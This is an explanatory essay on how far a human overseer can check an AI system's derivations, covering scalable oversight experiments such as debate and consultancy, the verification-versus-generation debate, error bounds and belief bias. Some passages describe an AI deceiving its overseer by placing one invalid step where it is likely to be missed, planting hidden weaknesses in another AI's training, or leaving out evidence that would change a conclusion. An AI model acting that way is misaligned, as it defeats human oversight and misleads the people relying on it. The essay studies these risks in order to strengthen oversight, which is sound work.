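# How far a human overseer can verify an AI system's derivations from premises the overseer already holds

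## What an overseer has to check in a derivation

AI systems now give people arguments as well as answers. AI safety researchers call the person who must decide whether to accept the AI's conclusion the overseer. Some arguments start only from things the overseer already accepts, such as the text of a contract, the rules of a game or a company's own accounts. The overseer then doesn't have to take any fact on the AI's word, but still has to check the reasoning. Whether careful reading is enough depends on how much of the reasoning a person can check, how long the checking takes and how often they miss an error. Logicians, computer scientists and AI safety researchers have each worked on parts of this problem.

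A builder buys steel bolts from a supplier. Under their contract, the builder owes the supplier $40,000 if at least 500 crates arrive by 30 June, not counting returned crates. The builder's ledger shows deliveries of 210, 180 and 130 crates and a return of 35. The finance manager, who has read the contract and keeps the ledger, asks an AI system whether the payment is due. The AI answers that it is not and gives its reasoning in twelve short steps, in which it adds the deliveries to get 520, subtracts the returns to get 485, compares that with 500 and applies the contract. The manager can redo all of this by hand.

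Suppose the contract now runs for six years, with monthly thresholds, penalties that carry over and prices that follow an index. The AI again concludes that the payment is not due, but it needs ten thousand steps to reach that conclusion. No step is harder than before, but at ten seconds each, reading them all takes almost twenty-eight hours.

In a third version, the derivation again has twelve steps, but the clause excludes only crates that were defective when they left the factory. One line of the derivation is the claim that the cracks in the returned bolts come from hydrogen absorbed during plating, not from damp in the builder's shed. Everything after that line follows from it. The manager is not a metallurgist and cannot tell whether the claim is true.

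### Premises, steps and conclusion

In all three versions, the manager has to check whether they hold the premises, whether each step follows, and whether the conclusion means what they think it means.

*Deductive and Inductive Arguments*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an argument as premises that serve as grounds for affirming a further statement, the conclusion. A derivation is an argument written as a chain of steps, and a premise is a statement that the chain relies on but does not support. The manager holds a premise when they accept it on grounds of their own. They hold the premise about the 35 returned crates, for example, because they entered the crates in the ledger themselves. The line about hydrogen is also a premise, although it appears in the middle of the derivation and looks like another step. No earlier line supports it, and the manager has only the AI's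 word for it.

A step is valid if its result must be true whenever the statements it draws on are true, so a step can be valid even when those statements are false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that if all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, then all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid even though its premises are false. A sound argument has valid steps and true premises, so its conclusion is true. Every step of the third derivation is valid, but the derivation is unsound if damp in the shed did cause the cracks.

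If a derivation starts from true premises and every step is valid, its conclusion is true, whether it has twelve steps or ten thousand. This is because each step draws only on the premises and on earlier results, which are themselves true. A single invalid step on the way to the conclusion removes this guarantee, even if the other 9,999 are valid. An overseer who finds such a step has lost a reason to believe the AI's conclusion but has not gained a reason to believe the opposite, since, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

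It can be hard to say which question a doubt belongs to. The inference from "Juan is a bachelor" to "Juan is not married" looks fine, but its form (he is one thing, so he is not some other thing) is not valid in general. Some logicians reply that the argument has an unstated premise, that all bachelors are unmarried. Derivations from contracts contain many such premises. Suppose the last 130 crates arrived on 30 June. Counting them as on time relies on reading "by 30 June" to include that day, and the manager who accepts the step has accepted that reading as a premise without noticing it.

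The overseer also has to check what the conclusion means. "The payment is not due" could mean that the builder will never owe the money, or that the builder will owe it once another fifteen crates arrive. A derivation may establish only the second, weaker claim while the manager reads it as the first and spends the $40,000 on something else. The encyclopedia's example of such ambiguity is "The King and Queen are visiting dignitaries", which can mean that the royal couple are calling on dignitaries or that they are themselves dignitaries on a visit. An inference that is valid on one reading fails on the other. Logicians avoid this problem by writing arguments in artificial languages whose grammar shows the logical form. Proof assistants, which are programs that check proofs written in such a language, use this method too, but somebody still has to check that the formal sentence means the same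 thing as the informal one.

An overseer has to check whether a derivation's premises are true and its steps valid, but does not need to know how the AI arrived at its answer. A derivation that the AI made up afterwards is as good as any other if it meets those two conditions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, stress that a language model's explanation of its answer may not reflect the process that produced it. They propose checking the explanation's content instead, by letting the user question a premise, ask for support for an inference, offer a counterexample or request a test that a computer can run.

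### Why a derivation can tell people something new

The AI's derivation can tell the manager something new even when the contract and the ledger already settle the matter. The standard models of epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief, have a well-known difficulty accounting for this. In these models, a person knows a statement when it is true in every possible world compatible with the person's information. If the manager knows the premises, they are true in all of those worlds. The conclusion is true in every world where the premises are true, so the manager counts as knowing it already. By the same reasoning, the models imply that everybody knows every theorem of mathematics.

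The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) calls this the problem of logical omniscience. Jaakko Hintikka, whose book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) founded the modern subject, saw the mismatch with ordinary speech from the beginning, noting that someone who knows p "may fail to see that p entails q", especially when the two statements are complicated.

A person who holds a set of premises does not automatically have the information that takes a great deal of work to extract from them. A respectable tradition holds instead that deduction never goes beyond what its premises contain. A passage quoted in *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* describes deduction as a technique that discloses the assertions concealed in a set of premises and makes us realise what we committed ourselves to in accepting them. The article objects that this account secures the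 foundations of logic but makes logic uninformative. D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, add a more technical objection. First-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", is undecidable, which means that no mechanical procedure can settle, for every argument, whether the conclusion follows. The simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not" does have such a procedure, but probably not a fast one. The textbook method lists every combination of true and false, which takes more than a billion rows for thirty basic statements.

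Robert Stalnaker attributes people's failure to see consequences of their beliefs to fragmentation. On his account, a person's beliefs lie in separate compartments, so they can miss whatever follows only from two compartments taken together. He pictures a machine with two components, each of which registers whether one of two numbers is odd or even. The machine has enough information to determine whether the sum is odd, but can't use it until someone adds a third component that connects the two. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo give the example of a crossword solver who can't think of an English word ending in MT, even though they know how to spell "dreamt" and would immediately say yes if asked whether it is such a word.

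Fragmentation, the division of beliefs into separate compartments, cannot fully explain why people miss what follows from their beliefs. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* cites Soysal's reply that a chess player may have all the rules and the whole position in mind at once and still not see the winning move. The article also discusses a case from Bjerring and Tang, in which a competent reasoner sees that one statement entails a second and that the second entails a third, yet cannot say whether the first entails the third. It suggests that the limit lies in how the mind processes what it represents, whether or not the beliefs are fragmented.

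Both accounts fit the manager. The manager may never have thought of a clause on page 4 and a ledger entry from March together until the derivation put them side by side. Even with all the premises in view, someone still has to combine them, which the derivation does on paper. Bjerring and Tang's case also suggests that after successfully checking ten thousand steps, the manager would be entitled to accept the conclusion, because a chain of valid steps is itself valid, but might still be unable to see at a glance why the conclusion is true.

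### Scalable oversight, and two gaps between the AI and its overseer

Research on how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them is called scalable oversight. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of using a limited amount of human oversight well. The now standard definition, from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), is supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The ten-thousand-step ledger is mostly a problem of the first kind, since it contains more material than one person has time to check, while the metallurgical line fits the later definition. Because no such superhuman system was available to study, Bowman and colleagues set out an experimental design that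 Ajeya Cotra had proposed, called sandwiching. In it, people without expertise try to get reliable answers from a model that is more capable than they are but not trustworthy, and experts take no part until the end, when they grade the result. *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that debate and related methods might not scale to superhuman systems.

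Much of the experimental work compares two set-ups, consultancy and debate, in which the overseer is called the judge. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this set-up as a baseline. The experimenters give the consultant the wrong answer to defend half of the time, so the judge cannot simply trust it. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers before the judge, and each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A manager who asks the AI why the 35 crates do not count is using consultancy, and Zhang and colleagues observe that most real use of AI advice takes this form. To turn it into a debate, the manager would have a second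 AI argue that the payment is due, and that AI might immediately point to the line about hydrogen.

The conclusions an experiment of this kind can support depend on whether the judge lacks information or ability. Michael and colleagues created an information gap: the experts had read a short story, while the judge saw only the excerpts they chose to reveal, on average at most 1.8% of the text in each round. That gap would close if the judge had the story and enough time to read it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call this limitation artificial because they expect future systems to differ from people in many other ways, including mathematical and logical reasoning. They therefore added tasks in which the judge and debaters have the same material and differ only in what they can do with it. This capability gap can be wide.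 Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples and needs no other information. Working alone, their debater model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% of the puzzles, and their judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines capability by the share of questions each party would answer correctly alone, and in its stronger version assumes that the judge ranks below both of the AIs advising it. A clever judge who has not read the story would also rank low on this measure, so a low score alone does not show whether the judge lacks information or reasoning ability.

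Specialist facts are hard to class as either a capability gap or an information gap. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements on subjects such as nuclear fusion and quantum computing. The questions were simple in structure and no text was hidden from the human judges, but before any debate they were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance. Carro and colleagues treat this as a difference in capability. In the case of the manager and the cracked bolts, it seems more useful to call it an information gap, because the AI has stated a fact that the manager does not hold. This gap is hard to close, since a laboratory report would be of little help to someone who cannot judge one, and some of what an AI knows may be even harder for people to check.

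An overseer who holds all the premises has closed the information gap, but the capability gap remains as wide as before. In the second version of the payment dispute, the manager already has every clause and every entry, but the AI can carry a calculation through ten thousand steps that the manager could not finish in three working days. Bowman and colleagues deliberately created a similar situation by giving people five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words. The participants had the whole story but could not get through it in time, so they had to rely on a model that they knew to be unreliable.

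## When checking a derivation costs less than finding it

Reading ten thousand steps about crates and penalties would take the manager almost twenty-eight hours. Finding those steps without the AI could take far longer, because the manager would also have to try many lines of reasoning that lead nowhere, which the AI has left out. How much time checking saves depends on how fully the AI has written out the derivation and on what kind of claim it supports.

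### Why finding a proof can take so much longer

In a fully written formal proof, every line is either a premise or the result of applying a stated rule to earlier lines. To check a line, a reader looks up the earlier lines and sees whether the rule gives that result. A proof with twice as many lines therefore takes roughly twice as long to check.

As proofs get longer, the work of finding one can grow much faster than the work of checking it. Suppose a person could write any of ten lines at each point, and only one sequence of twenty lines reaches the conclusion. A computer that tried a billion of the 10²⁰ possible sequences every second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all, while a reader who has the right sequence checks twenty lines. If the proof has forty lines, the reader's work doubles and the number of sequences rises to 10⁴⁰. Mathematicians do much better than this blind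 search because they recognise promising lines and rule out many bad ones at once, but nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth in every case.

Computer scientists study this difference through a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, and no certificate passes the check when the answer is "no". "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

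The number 83 is a certificate that 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 90, because one multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Someone without the certificate might divide by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and would fail 22 times before reaching 83. The difference becomes enormous with larger numbers, and the security of the internet depends on it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) uses the product of two 1,000-digit primes, which is practically impossible to factor, although a computer can check the two factors in a split second.

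The question "does this statement have a formal proof of at most n lines?" also belongs to NP, as long as the lines have limited length, because the proof is the certificate. The class P contains the questions a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains questions outside P, though no one has proved it. If they are right, checking is sometimes fundamentally easier than finding.

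The definition of NP requires a short, quickly checkable proof for every "yes" answer, but not for "no" answers. Anyone shown an assignment of true and false to the basic statements that makes an argument's premises true and its conclusion false can confirm in moments that the argument is invalid. Showing that no such assignment exists can mean checking every row of the truth table, which has about a billion rows for thirty basic statements. A derivation may show this in a few lines, though many complexity theorists suspect that some valid arguments have no short derivation in any proof system.

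### Whether checking is easier in general

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, would like AIs to do much of their research while people check the results. This plan works only if checking the research takes less effort than doing it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build.

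His best numbers come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). Even so, different committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. The committees were also judging which papers deserved a place at the conference, which reviewers can do without checking every step of a proof.

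Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, also thinks checking is usually easier. He points out that catching fraud takes a tiny fraction of the effort of committing it, and that he can tell whether software is useful to him more easily than he can write it.

John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, disagrees. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he argues that people get this intuition from thinking about problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. If so, NP shows only that checking is easier than finding for problems where checking is easy.

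He offers a problem where checking is harder than finding. It is trivial to write a program that halts, or eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. But no program can correctly decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, loops forever if H outputs that D halts, and halts if H outputs that D loops forever. H would be wrong about D, so no such H exists.

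Christiano replied that the person who asks for the work can refuse cases that are hard to check. He compared the task to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Measuring a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments, but the customer can just ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts might receive one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic. The customer can reject it and ask for one that more obviously halts.

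Wentworth doubted that this would work against an adversary. A verifier has to handle any input, and an adversary looks for inputs that seem obvious to the verifier but are wrong. He thought reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, he wrote, almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a "meaningful probability" of catching a cheat.

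Leike concedes part of Wentworth's point. A malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in another AI by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it in the code. Leike also thinks that when reviewers can't safely run code, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a flaw someone has hidden in it.

Christiano's more important reply was that a security hole may be very hard to find, but is usually easy to confirm once somebody correctly reports it, and a second AI could do the reporting. Finding holes is hard because a defender has to watch everything, while an attacker can put all their effort into one spot. He had looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. He asked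 for examples of vulnerabilities that remain hard to confirm even after they are reported.

Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is very weak evidence. He took the unreliability of juries as a sign that an ordinary person may be unable to confirm a fault in one lawyer's case even after another lawyer exposes it. Christiano thought researchers could test this by looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. With software, someone who can't convince others of a flaw by explaining it can also demonstrate it by carrying out the attack. This seems right for software, but many derivations have no such test. If the manager can't follow an objection to a reading of the contract, he or she has no test to run that would show whether the objection is correct.

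Another participant in the discussion raised a harder problem for Christiano. Suppose the AI reports a flaw, people fix it, and the AI reports another. However often this repeats, people have confirmed only that particular flaws existed, but they want to know that none remain. An AI that they can trust about each reported flaw may still be untrustworthy when it stops reporting them. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses a website like Instagram as an example of easy checking, because a team of engineers needs years to write the code, while people can quickly see whether the site works. They can't confirm in the same way that it has no security holes.

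### What a derivation adds

In Wentworth's halting example, the verifier receives only a program. One commenter distinguished two questions that people call verification. "Does this program compute this function?" is undecidable in general, while "Is this a proof that this program computes this function?" is routine. Likewise, no method can decide for every program whether it halts, but a computer can check whether a given text is a correct formal proof that a particular program halts.

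A program that starts with a positive whole number and repeatedly subtracts 7 until the result is below 7 must halt, because the number cannot keep falling by 7 forever while staying at 7 or above. A reader can check this proof without a general method for deciding which programs halt. If an author sends a proof that is too hard to follow, the reader can send it back with the program.

In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato make precise the common belief that finding true statements about what a program does is harder than checking statements someone else has supplied. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no general method can decide non-trivial questions about the behaviour of every program, but this doesn't prevent someone from proving that one particular program is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's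 Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), criticises popular accounts that took a paper building on Rice's result to show that nobody can design complex AI systems without unintended consequences.

Some true claims, however, have no proof to check. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* derives this from the halting problem. Suppose every true statement had a proof from some fixed set of axioms. A computer could then list all the proofs until it reached either a proof that a given program halts or a proof that it doesn't. This would solve the halting problem, which no computer can do. An AI could therefore be right that a program never halts even though this can't be derived from the axioms its overseer accepts.

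When the AI has a derivation, checking it largely answers the worry that confirming one flaw after another never shows that none remains. Any invalid step in the manager's derivation must be one of its ten thousand steps, so checking them all without making a mistake would reveal it. A person reviewing software for security has no such list, because attackers may use the software in ways that nobody has written down. Christiano's optimism therefore seems better founded for fully written derivations than for most of the work that he and Wentworth were arguing about.

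This answer covers only the steps of a derivation, not its premises. In a discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth imagines an AI giving him a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best one for him by his own long-term values. He writes that he could not verify the proof because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell which assumptions about them are correct. The manager in the payment dispute avoids this difficulty only because they hold every premise about the contract and the ledger.

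### When the author leaves out steps

People rarely write derivations in full. Mathematicians skip the steps they expect readers to supply, and an AI's explanation in ordinary English also leaves out steps. A reader checking the derivation has to find the missing steps, so checking it includes some of the work of finding it.

The effort of checking a derivation depends on how the author spreads out the omitted lines. In the earlier search, with ten possible lines at each point, if the author leaves out twenty lines in ten separate places, two at a time, each gap has 100 possible fillings and the reader tries at most 1,000 in all. If the author leaves out twenty lines in a row, there are 10²⁰ possible fillings. If the author gives only the premises and the conclusion, checking the derivation is the same task as finding it. A reader who fails to fill a gap can't tell whether the step is invalid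 or just difficult.

Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, works on proofs that run to scores of pages, where one wrong minus sign can invalidate the main result. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) imagines an AI that writes 100 research papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 every day to find the flawed one and might still miss its subtle error. He thinks that verifying a paper at the edge of current research may not be much easier than producing it. He asks why he shouldn't work out the mathematics himself if he has to check a theorem that thoroughly before building on it.

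Published mathematics already contains errors and steps left to the reader. Kontorovich accepts this but says that mathematicians learn to judge how reliable a human author is, for example from the quality of the exposition or the handling of unusual cases. If a single AI produced a hundred papers a day, he would have no such way to tell the reliable ones from the rest. He quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who feels less motivated to read a paper properly when its author is a language model that would readily gloss over gaps in the argument.

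Kontorovich is giving his judgement as a working mathematician and has no measurements of checking time. His estimate is compatible with Leike's figure of 12 hours against 1,000, because a conference reviewer decides whether a paper looks good enough, while Kontorovich wants to know that every step holds. He also concludes that any error rate above zero makes such a tool unusable, which is too strict for many overseers. A mathematician builds further theorems on each result, but the manager is deciding on a single $40,000 payment and might reasonably accept a 1% risk of being wrong.

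An AI can remove the gaps by writing out every step, but this makes the derivation much longer. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis objected to formal proofs of program correctness on these grounds. They expected program verification to fail because it lacks the social process by which mathematicians come to believe a theorem, reading its proof and discussing it with each other. Rolph Recto quotes their complaint that "Verifications cannot really be read", since even a short one takes heroic effort to read.

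Length alone can also make a derivation impossible for a person to check. At ten seconds a step, someone who works eight hours a day, 250 days a year, can check 720,000 steps a year, or about 29 million in a forty-year career. Even a small problem can exceed that. Checking the truth table for thirty basic statements, at ten seconds a row, would take about 340 years without a break.

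## How doubts about premises and missed errors reach the conclusion

Even the conclusion of a twelve-step derivation is open to doubt. The finance manager keeps the ledger, but a clerk may have entered 210 crates on a day when 230 arrived. The total after returns would then be 505, and the builder would owe the $40,000. The manager may also accept a step that does not follow. Each mistake is unlikely, but the manager needs to know how much they should lower confidence in the conclusion when taken together.

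### Adding up the doubts

In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, the philosopher Ernest Adams and his coauthor Levine define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. In a valid derivation, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with establishing this in 1966.

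A valid derivation can have a false conclusion only if at least one premise is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the premises' individual chances of being false. If one premise has a 2% chance of being false and another has a 3% chance, the conclusion has at most a 5% chance of being false. It reaches 5% only if the premises are never both false and the conclusion is false whenever either premise is.

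This bound assumes that every step is valid. An overseer who may have missed an error can extend it by treating "this step is valid" as a further claim for each step. If all the premises are true and all the steps are valid, the conclusion is true, so the same reasoning gives

uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ (u₁ + … + uₘ) + (e₁ + … + eₙ),

where each u is the uncertainty of a premise and each e is the chance that a step contains an error the overseer has missed. The logician John Venn described the effect in the nineteenth century. In a passage that the physicist Richard Cox quotes, Venn remarks that we can scarcely feel as certain of the result of a long deduction as of its premises.

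Suppose an overseer is 99% confident in each of ten premises, and each of forty steps has a 0.5% chance of containing an undetected error. The chance that any premise is false is at most 10 × 1% = 10%, and the chance that any step contains an undetected error is at most 40 × 0.5% = 20%. The overseer can therefore be sure only that the conclusion is at least 70% likely to be true.

If all fifty possible errors are independent, the chance that none of them occurs is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.995⁴⁰, or about 74%. If the errors tend to occur together, for example because one misreading would cause them all, this chance can be as high as 99%. The conclusion may be somewhat more probable than this, because a flawed derivation can still end in a true statement.

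Adams and Levine stress that the independence of errors is an empirical assumption that logic alone cannot justify. They call an inference "deceptively deductive" if it looks purely logical but its conclusion is probable only because errors in the premises are independent. A manager who treats errors in the ledger entries as independent is assuming that no single cause, such as one careless clerk, produced several of them.

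The 0.5% figure combines how often the AI writes an invalid step with how often the overseer misses one. For example, it would result if the AI got 5% of its steps wrong and the overseer missed a tenth of those errors. The figure can mislead when the AI is trying to deceive the overseer, because the AI then needs only one invalid step and can choose where to put it. If the overseer misses 60% of errors of some kind, a 40-step derivation with one such error gets through 60% of the time, however carefully the overseer reads the other 39 steps.

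Long derivations need extremely reliable checking. If each step has a 0.5% chance of containing an undetected error, the bound guarantees nothing after 200 steps, even if the premises are certain. If the manager will accept a 1% risk of being wrong about the $40,000, the chance of an undetected error must average no more than one in a million per step over the ten-thousand-step derivation.

A conclusion is safer when it does not depend on every premise. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. Suppose each report has a 1% chance of being wrong. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on all 1,000 reports, so their uncertainties add up to far more than 100% and the bound is uninformative. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats can be false only if at least 30 of the 629 reports are wrong. By Adams and Levine's formula,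 the chance of that is at most 21%, and if the errors are independent, it is less than one in a billion. The manager's conclusion that the payment is not due has a similar margin, because it requires only that fewer than 500 crates count and would still hold if the count were off by fourteen.

A refined version of the bound gives each premise a weight. A premise the derivation needs counts in full, a premise with one interchangeable substitute counts half, and an unused premise counts for nothing. Suppose the ledger and the carrier's collection note both record the 35 returned crates, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong. If either record is enough, together they add at most 2% to the conclusion's uncertainty, and only 0.04% if their errors are independent. If the clerk copied the ledger entry from the note, the ledger adds almost no protection. Adams and Levine suggest taking the most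 care with the premises that have the largest weights, which for the manager include the clause that sets the threshold.

### Rejecting a premise because the conclusion is incredible

Suppose an AI correctly adds up the ledger and concludes that 4,850 crates arrived in June, but the builder's yard has room for only 600. The manager should not believe the conclusion, because it is much more likely that somebody typed an extra zero.

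If a valid derivation has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises is false. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, uses this to separate implication from inference. Implication is a relation between statements and has no exceptions. Inference, or reasoning, is a person changing their beliefs, and it can remove old beliefs as well as add new ones. Someone who believes p and believes that if p then q, but finds q absurd, may do better to give up one of those beliefs than to accept q. Harman (2012), in *Change in View*, says just as cautiously that the fact that one's beliefs immediately imply a statement "can be" a reason to believe it.

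Adams's bound also works in reverse. If the manager is 99.9% sure that the conclusion is false, the uncertainties of the premises and steps must add up to at least 99.9%. A manager who had put that total at 30% must raise it or become less sure that the conclusion is false.

Whether the manager should accept the conclusion or doubt the derivation depends on which was more likely beforehand, the conclusion or a mistake in the derivation. Suppose the manager first gave the conclusion a probability of 1 in 1,000, for reasons unconnected with any doubts about the derivation. The derivation rules out the possibility that everything in it holds and the conclusion is false. If the derivation had a 74% chance of being free of error, ruling this out raises the probability of the conclusion only to about 0.4%, and the manager should assume that something in the derivation is wrong. With a 99.99% chance,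 the probability of the conclusion rises to about 91%, and the manager should probably accept it.

An overseer can therefore reasonably reject a premise if they have good evidence against the conclusion from outside the premises, such as the size of the yard, but rejecting it only because they dislike the conclusion protects a prejudice. If the manager doubts the ledger only after the AI concludes that the builder owes the money, it is fair to ask whether they would have doubted the same entry had it saved the builder $40,000. A manager with an honest doubt can also look for the mistake, for example by comparing the ledger with the delivery notes.

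Dropping a premise also affects other decisions that relied on it. If the builder has already claimed a refund for the 35 returned crates, a manager who now rejects that entry has to give up the refund too. Harman holds that people should keep their beliefs coherent and change them no more than necessary, which makes it harder to reject a premise in one dispute and rely on it in the next. He also allows that someone without time to find the best revision may live with a contradiction for a while and try to isolate it. The manager could postpone the payment decision and avoid using the doubtful entries for anything else.

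Overseeing a more capable AI is hard when the AI is right about something surprising. Derivations are useful partly because they reveal consequences that people have not noticed, so an overseer who drops a premise whenever it leads to a surprising conclusion will learn little from them. To reasonably accept such a conclusion, the overseer needs to know that the derivation has a very low chance of error, and a person reading ordinary prose can rarely be that sure.

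### What the AI leaves out

An AI that uses only premises the manager holds still chooses which of them to mention. In a deductive argument this choice is harmless. Suppose the AI argues that the payment is due only if at least 500 crates count, that 485 count, and that the payment is therefore not due. It leaves out that the supplier is short of cash and that another fifteen crates will arrive on 1 July. If both premises are true, the conclusion is true regardless of what the AI left out.

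A letter in which the builder agreed to pay for 480 crates would change the answer, but only by making the first premise false. An omission that breaks the derivation also shows up when the manager checks the steps. If the AI reports 520 deliveries and leaves out the returns, the step from "520 crates arrived" to "at least 500 crates count" is invalid, because the contract excludes returned crates.

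An omission can still make the manager too confident in a premise. Adams and Levine point out that probabilities, unlike truth-values, change when people get new information. If the manager remembers that a temporary clerk kept the ledger in May, their confidence in that month's entries could fall from 99% to 90%. If the AI never mentions the clerk, the manager may stay more confident than their own knowledge supports.

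Omission does far more damage in a probable argument, where true premises make a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose the manager asks whether the next delivery will arrive on time. The builder's records cover 100 deliveries, 60 of them on time, but the last ten were all late because the supplier had changed carriers. The AI lists twenty on-time deliveries and concludes that the next one will probably be on time too. Every premise is true, the manager already holds all of them, and each gives some support to the conclusion. But once the last ten deliveries are added, the premises no longer make the conclusion likely.

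The manager can't find this fault by checking the AI's argument line by line, because nothing in it is false. Philosophers hold that a judgement of probability should rest on all the relevant evidence a person has, a rule they call the requirement of total evidence. To see whether the AI has followed it, the manager has to search through everything they know about the supplier. Unlike a complete deductive derivation, a probable argument doesn't contain everything that needs checking, so checking it can take as much effort as working out the answer alone.

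Much practical reasoning mixes deductive and non-deductive steps. A derivation about a contract may be deductive except for one line, such as "the supplier has always accepted our count, so it will accept this one". A manager checking the derivation then has to think about what the AI may have left out at that line, even if every other step is valid.

### How often readers miss an invalid step

A 0.5% chance of an undetected error in each step may be too low, because untrained readers often accept conclusions that do not follow from the premises, especially conclusions they believe. Evans, Barston and Pollard tested this in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983) using syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises relating three categories. In their first experiment, 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic read four short passages, each containing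 a syllogism. They had to treat the passages as true and say whether the conclusion necessarily followed.

One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises. If some cigarettes were inexpensive and not addictive, and the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, both premises would be true but the conclusion would be false, because every addictive thing would be a cigarette.

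Evans and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind. The table gives the share of conclusions that participants accepted as following from the premises.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Second (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Third (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

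In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. In the third, Evans and colleagues rewrote the instructions to stress logical necessity, but students still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Psychologists call this belief bias. Because of it, an overseer is most likely to miss an error when they already believe the AI's conclusion. A manager who expects not to owe the money should therefore take the most care in checking a derivation that concludes they don't owe it.

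Newstead, Pollard and colleagues discuss two explanations of belief bias in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. People may examine the logic only when they find the conclusion unbelievable, or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. If the first explanation is right, overseers might do better by studying the premises before looking at the conclusion. Evans and colleagues recorded participants explaining their answers, and according to *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task*, those who referred to the premises first tended to reason better. This correlation fits the idea, but careful reasoners may simply be more likely to start with the premises.

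Picking out reliable readers in advance may also be hard. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and their answer to the first barely predicted their answer to the second. Of the 16 who accepted the first argument, 9 accepted the second, as did 8 of the 16 who rejected the first.

Cruz, Hayes and colleagues argue in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* that probabilistic theories of reasoning do not need the contrast between logic and belief behind these experiments. The manager who rejected the total of 4,850 crates was right to consider how believable it was. But an overseer checking whether a step is valid has the same task that Evans and colleagues gave their students, and the believability of the conclusion does not help with that task.

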